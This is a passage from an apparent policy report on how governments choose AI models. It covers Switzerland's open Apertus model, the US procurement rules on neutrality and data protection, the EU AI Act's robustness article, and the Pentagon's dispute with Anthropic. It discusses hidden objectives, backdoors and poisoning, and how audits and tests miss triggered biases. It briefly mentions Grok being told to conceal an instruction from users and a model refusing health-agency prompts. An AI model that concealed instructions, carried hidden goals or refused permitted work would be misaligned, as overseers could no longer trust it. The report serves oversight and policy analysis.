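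Openness therefore makes it harder for the developers to hide something in the model and easier to investigate a suspicion, but it doesn't prove that nothing is hidden there.

### How well it performs

In the team's own tests, the first Apertus scored well below other models of its time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six tests that the team had not used during development and on a separate test of knowledge about Switzerland.

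| Model | What its developers published | Six-test average | Swiss knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Weights, data and code | 51.4 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Weights, data and code | 58.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Weights | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Weights | 64.9 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Weights | 65.8 | 74.3 |

Open data can't explain the whole gap, since OLMo 2, which also has open training data, beat Apertus on the six tests with less than half as many parameters. Apertus did better than Llama at translating between German and Romansh, which suits an office like Ticino's. The team didn't try to make Apertus resist attempts to get around its safeguards, and expects whoever runs it to add protection.

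Liip, a Zurich agency that builds an AI search tool for the city's residents, compared Apertus 1.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 20 questions. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* reports that Luna won six, Apertus won two and they tied on 12. The first version of Apertus had lost nine and won three against the older GPT-4o-mini. Twenty questions are too few for a precise ranking, and by late 2026 OpenAI had newer models than Luna.

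Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Ibrahim that Apertus still lagged on faithfulness, meaning that the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project. Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses it for clients, prefers it for many translations but rates it below other open-weight models as an agent. Federico Magnolfi, a manager there, estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

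### Build, adapt or buy

Supporters of public models don't expect them to beat commercial ones. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), argues that work on Apertus trains specialists and that the model gives others a base for their own applications. Few students elsewhere get to work on a modern model. A government with such specialists can also judge suppliers' claims better. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

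In an interview published by the IT company ti&m, a member of the project recommends Apertus to organisations that don't want to rely on American or Chinese providers, because they can host it themselves and keep control of their data.

But any open-weight model offers that control. Ticino's migration files would be just as private if the canton ran Qwen on the same machines, and leaving the server open to the internet would expose them with either model. Apertus also lets the canton know what data the model was trained on, and the canton has to decide whether that is worth weaker performance on some tasks. Adapting an existing model also costs far less than training a new one, but whoever adapts it inherits whatever the original developer put in and depends on companies that could stop releasing their weights.

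A commercial service can give better answers, and some providers add enclaves or contracts that limit what data they keep. This may be the safest choice for a tool that answers citizens' questions, because a wrong answer about benefits harms a claimant whether or not somebody planted it. But the buyer gives up the access to training data that Apertus offers.

Apertus makes good sense for translation, where it is strong and staff can compare the result with the original. The case for using it to answer questions or act as an agent is much weaker so far. Because Apertus is free to use, an agency can decide task by task whether to use it, without paying to build anything.

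Governments have to decide whether to keep funding a public model, because every new version needs money. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how to allocate them. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. If funding stopped, agencies could keep the weights they had, but the model would become outdated and nobody would be obliged to act on new deletion requests.

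## Government rules on which AI systems agencies may use

Ticino could decide for itself which jobs to give Apertus, but many public bodies have to choose within rules that a central government sets. The United States mostly uses its power as a buyer and writes conditions into contracts. The European Union regulates risky uses of AI, whoever the user is. In early December 2026 the main rules were at different stages:

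| Rule | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on "woke AI" and budget office memorandum M-26-04 | In force; the memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless renewed | Inaccurate or ideologically slanted answers |
| AI contract clause of the US General Services Administration (GSA) | In effect since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking still to come | Misuse of government data |
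| No Adversarial AI Act (US) | A bill, introduced in June 2025 | Models from China and other rival states |
| Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | Adopted, but most of the public uses it covers have until 2 December 2027 or later | Tampering and attacks |

### What "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" demand

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

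The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asked for them or can easily find out about them.

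That exception means a vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a slant, for example by showing the agency its system prompt. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased and not to mention this to users. That instruction would have been a clear breach if xAI had hidden it, but once xAI published the prompt, the company could have argued that it complied.

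The order left the details to the White House budget office, whose director set them out in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo applies to every new contract for a language model. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

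A vendor must supply at least four things: an acceptable use policy, which explains what the product is and isn't for; a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores; guides for users; and a contact point for complaints about biased answers.

None of these would expose a hidden objective, because the developer writes the card and chooses which tests to include, and users can complain only about a slant they notice. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

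An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it. The optional items include system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, any training done outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. The last item would be useful to request for a product built on DeepSeek, given China's rules on what models may write. But a reseller may not know what the original developer did, and a dishonest reseller can withhold it. System prompts also don't account for everything a model does. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions even though its prompt didn't mention him.

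The memorandum also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. This protects trade secrets but rules out most white-box audits. Two large groups of models are exempt from the mandatory requirements: national security systems and models that agencies download under a free open-source licence. Agencies only have to check the downloaded models themselves.

A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product. This threat should deter companies from slanting a model in ways an agency could prove, but it does much less to deter covert slanting. A secretly steered model could therefore pass with complete documentation.

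### The GSA clause: data protection and a right to test

The GSA's clause mainly covers confidentiality, which M-26-04 hardly addresses. The agency circulated a draft in March 2026 and a revised one in June, then issued the clause around the end of September. It is a class deviation, a change to the agency's purchasing rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

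The General Services Administration's AI contract clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools that process government data with a language model. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency therefore doesn't have to rely on the promises in the vendor's standard contract.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have barred vendors from training models on government data or using it for advertising. Vendor staff could read the data only when strictly necessary, and the government would see a log of each occasion. The data had to stay within agreed services, and vendors had to delete it at the end of the contract and certify the deletion. These terms would have forbidden hosts to forward requests to MiniMax.

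The final clause extends the duties to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this approach, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It suits AI services because the company that leaks a prompt is often not the one that built the model.

Contractors demonstrate compliance mostly through paperwork. A contractor must show that it passed the terms on, collected signed statements from its subcontractors and documented its checks on them. It must also report a material violation within 72 hours, but it can do so only if it knows about the violation. The three providers in the Dragos study learned of their break-ins from Dragos.

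GSA softened the clause's bias requirements and removed most of the neutrality wording after *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. Vendors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the executive order and M-26-04 still apply, so agencies can't ignore neutrality when they write the rest of the contract.

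The government also has the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. This testing is more valuable than any document M-26-04 lists because it doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty. In the March draft, the government could keep its test questions secret, which would make it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass. But testers who see only the model's answers can easily miss a bias that appears rarely or only in response to a trigger.

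Vendors must also give notice within seven days of a material change that makes answers more biased or less truthful. That would have been slow for Grok, which was praising Hitler within days of receiving new instructions. A company that secretly introduced a bias would not report it. The March draft had a better safeguard. It asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. Agencies could use that time to ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers.

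That draft also asked vendors to disclose known biases from commercial interests, advertising or endorsements. M-26-04 doesn't mention advertisers, although a travel or benefits assistant that favours a sponsor may do more everyday harm than one with a political slant.

### Limits on Chinese models

GSA first proposed to ban all foreign AI from its contracts, including components that a non-US entity had developed or controlled. This would have excluded Switzerland's Apertus along with DeepSeek. By August, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had welcomed a shift to screening foreign ownership based on risk.

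The final clause exempts contractors from passing the requirements on foreign control down to suppliers of "fully open" models, whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public. Apertus appears to qualify, but open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen don't, because their developers keep the training data private. The distinction is sensible because outsiders can investigate a suspicion about Apertus much more easily than one about those models.

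The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would require a federal council to list AI from companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use the listed AI except for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get off the list by proving that none of these countries controlled it.

A ban based only on the seller's nationality would not cover American products built on Chinese models, such as Cursor's, so agencies would also need to know which model each product uses.

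These limits all depend on where a model comes from and who controls its maker, not on how it behaves. They would allow an American model with a secret loyalty, but might exclude a harmless model distilled from a Chinese one, even if it had lost the original's censorship, as CTGT's did. Still, audits can't reliably find hidden objectives, so for sensitive work an agency has good reason to avoid a developer that a rival state can compel to cooperate. For translating public leaflets on an isolated machine, a ban would deprive the agency of a cheap and capable tool and do little for security.

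### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the American neutrality principle. Its Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets public benefits or asylum, and some that police and courts use.

A high-risk system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

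- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with a ready-made component that the provider builds on
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting personal details from a model that has memorised them

This list matches the technical threats much better than the American rules do. A provider that built a benefits system on a downloaded model would have to consider whether somebody had planted a backdoor in it, whichever country the model came from.

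But the article may not cover the AI assistant that summarises claimants' files for caseworkers. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A supplier could argue that a summary is preparatory, although a caseworker who relies on it may never see what it left out.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, asylum and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems for public authorities that are already on the market when the rules start must comply by 2 August 2030. For now, a European agency that wants these protections has to put them in its contracts.

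Providers must document their security measures, but for most public uses they assess their own compliance. The European rules resemble M-26-04 in this respect, but European regulators can also demand a high-risk system's training data and sometimes its source code. Auditors have found hidden objectives by searching training data, so this power could be very useful if regulators have the staff to use it.

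A developer could still covertly steer its own system without breaching the Act. Article 15 covers tampering by unauthorised third parties, and an owner who orders a change to the company's model is not one. Banerjee and Aarne's wider idea of integrity would cover such a change. Other parts of the Act restrict manipulation and discrimination, but a slight preference for the owner's products might breach neither restriction.

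### Whether a neutrality rule is itself a way to steer models

A government that defines neutrality can use the definition to promote its own views. The executive order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. A vendor afraid of losing its contract might therefore train its model to play down studies of discrimination when a health official asks for a summary of research on why death rates in childbirth differ by race. If the vendor sells the same model to everyone, ordinary users would get the same cautious answer, just as foreign users of DeepSeek get answers that suit Chinese rules.

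The argument for the order is that any buyer may specify what it buys. A ministry can require that a model not lecture its staff, just as it can require plain language or accurate arithmetic. The order cites real failures, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers or build a separate government version, whereas China's rules apply to every service offered to the public there. The truth-seeking principle also offers some protection, since a model that omitted sound research on childbirth would breach it.

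The defence is convincing when the requirement is specific enough to test and a company that refuses it loses only the sale. The American rules don't fully meet the first condition. "Ideological dogmas" is vague, and the GSA clause lets the government assess models for any "other factors" it chooses. M-26-04 dropped the reference to DEI when it restated the principle, which makes the wording more even-handed but no more precise. A 2026 dispute over what the military could do with Anthropic's model Claude severely tested the second condition.

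### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

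According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

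Congress wrote the supply chain law for covert attacks. It defines the risk as the possibility that an adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon accordingly warned that Claude "could contain hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it during a military operation.

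There was little evidence for this. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down the copies running on military systems, and it could not see the prompts. The limits on use existed only in the contract. The Pentagon eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hidden objectives are hard to find in any of these models, so the comparison does not show that Claude was safe, but it gave the Pentagon no reason to single out Anthropic.

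The Pentagon had a better argument about control. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations, and a senior official testified that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission, in real time, before making an exception. Anthropic's executives are not accountable to voters, and a vendor's restrictions can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by switching suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

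On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had no basis for calling it a saboteur. The day after the formal designation, the same official who had called Anthropic hostile wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin accepted that the department could choose its AI vendor but found the much wider punishment illegal.

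Anthropic lost a second case. The Pentagon had also designated the company a supply chain risk under another law, according to a brief from Anthropic (2026), and Anthropic challenged that decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. MeriTalk reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation, saying that judges should not manage "how, and through whom" the military obtains vital AI during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

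Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so, and Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

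The dispute weakens the claim that a vendor can simply walk away. Because of its refusal, Anthropic for a time lost customers across the civilian government that had no part in the argument about weapons. The housing finance regulator, the Treasury and the health department all stopped using Claude within days. The pressure also affected draft purchasing rules. GSA's March draft, published soon after the break, would have required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing work because of a vendor's own policies. GSA dropped the broad licence in June, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

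Anthropic kept its two limits, and its standing with agencies outside the military later improved. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that on 27 October GSA expanded an agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude. The Pentagon continued to exclude Anthropic.

Because the demand and the refusal were public, courts could examine them and other customers could judge the limits. If a developer gave in privately to a demand to change its model's answers, courts and customers would have much less to examine. M-26-04 might not reveal such a change, because its optional question about changes required by governments excludes those required by the US federal government.
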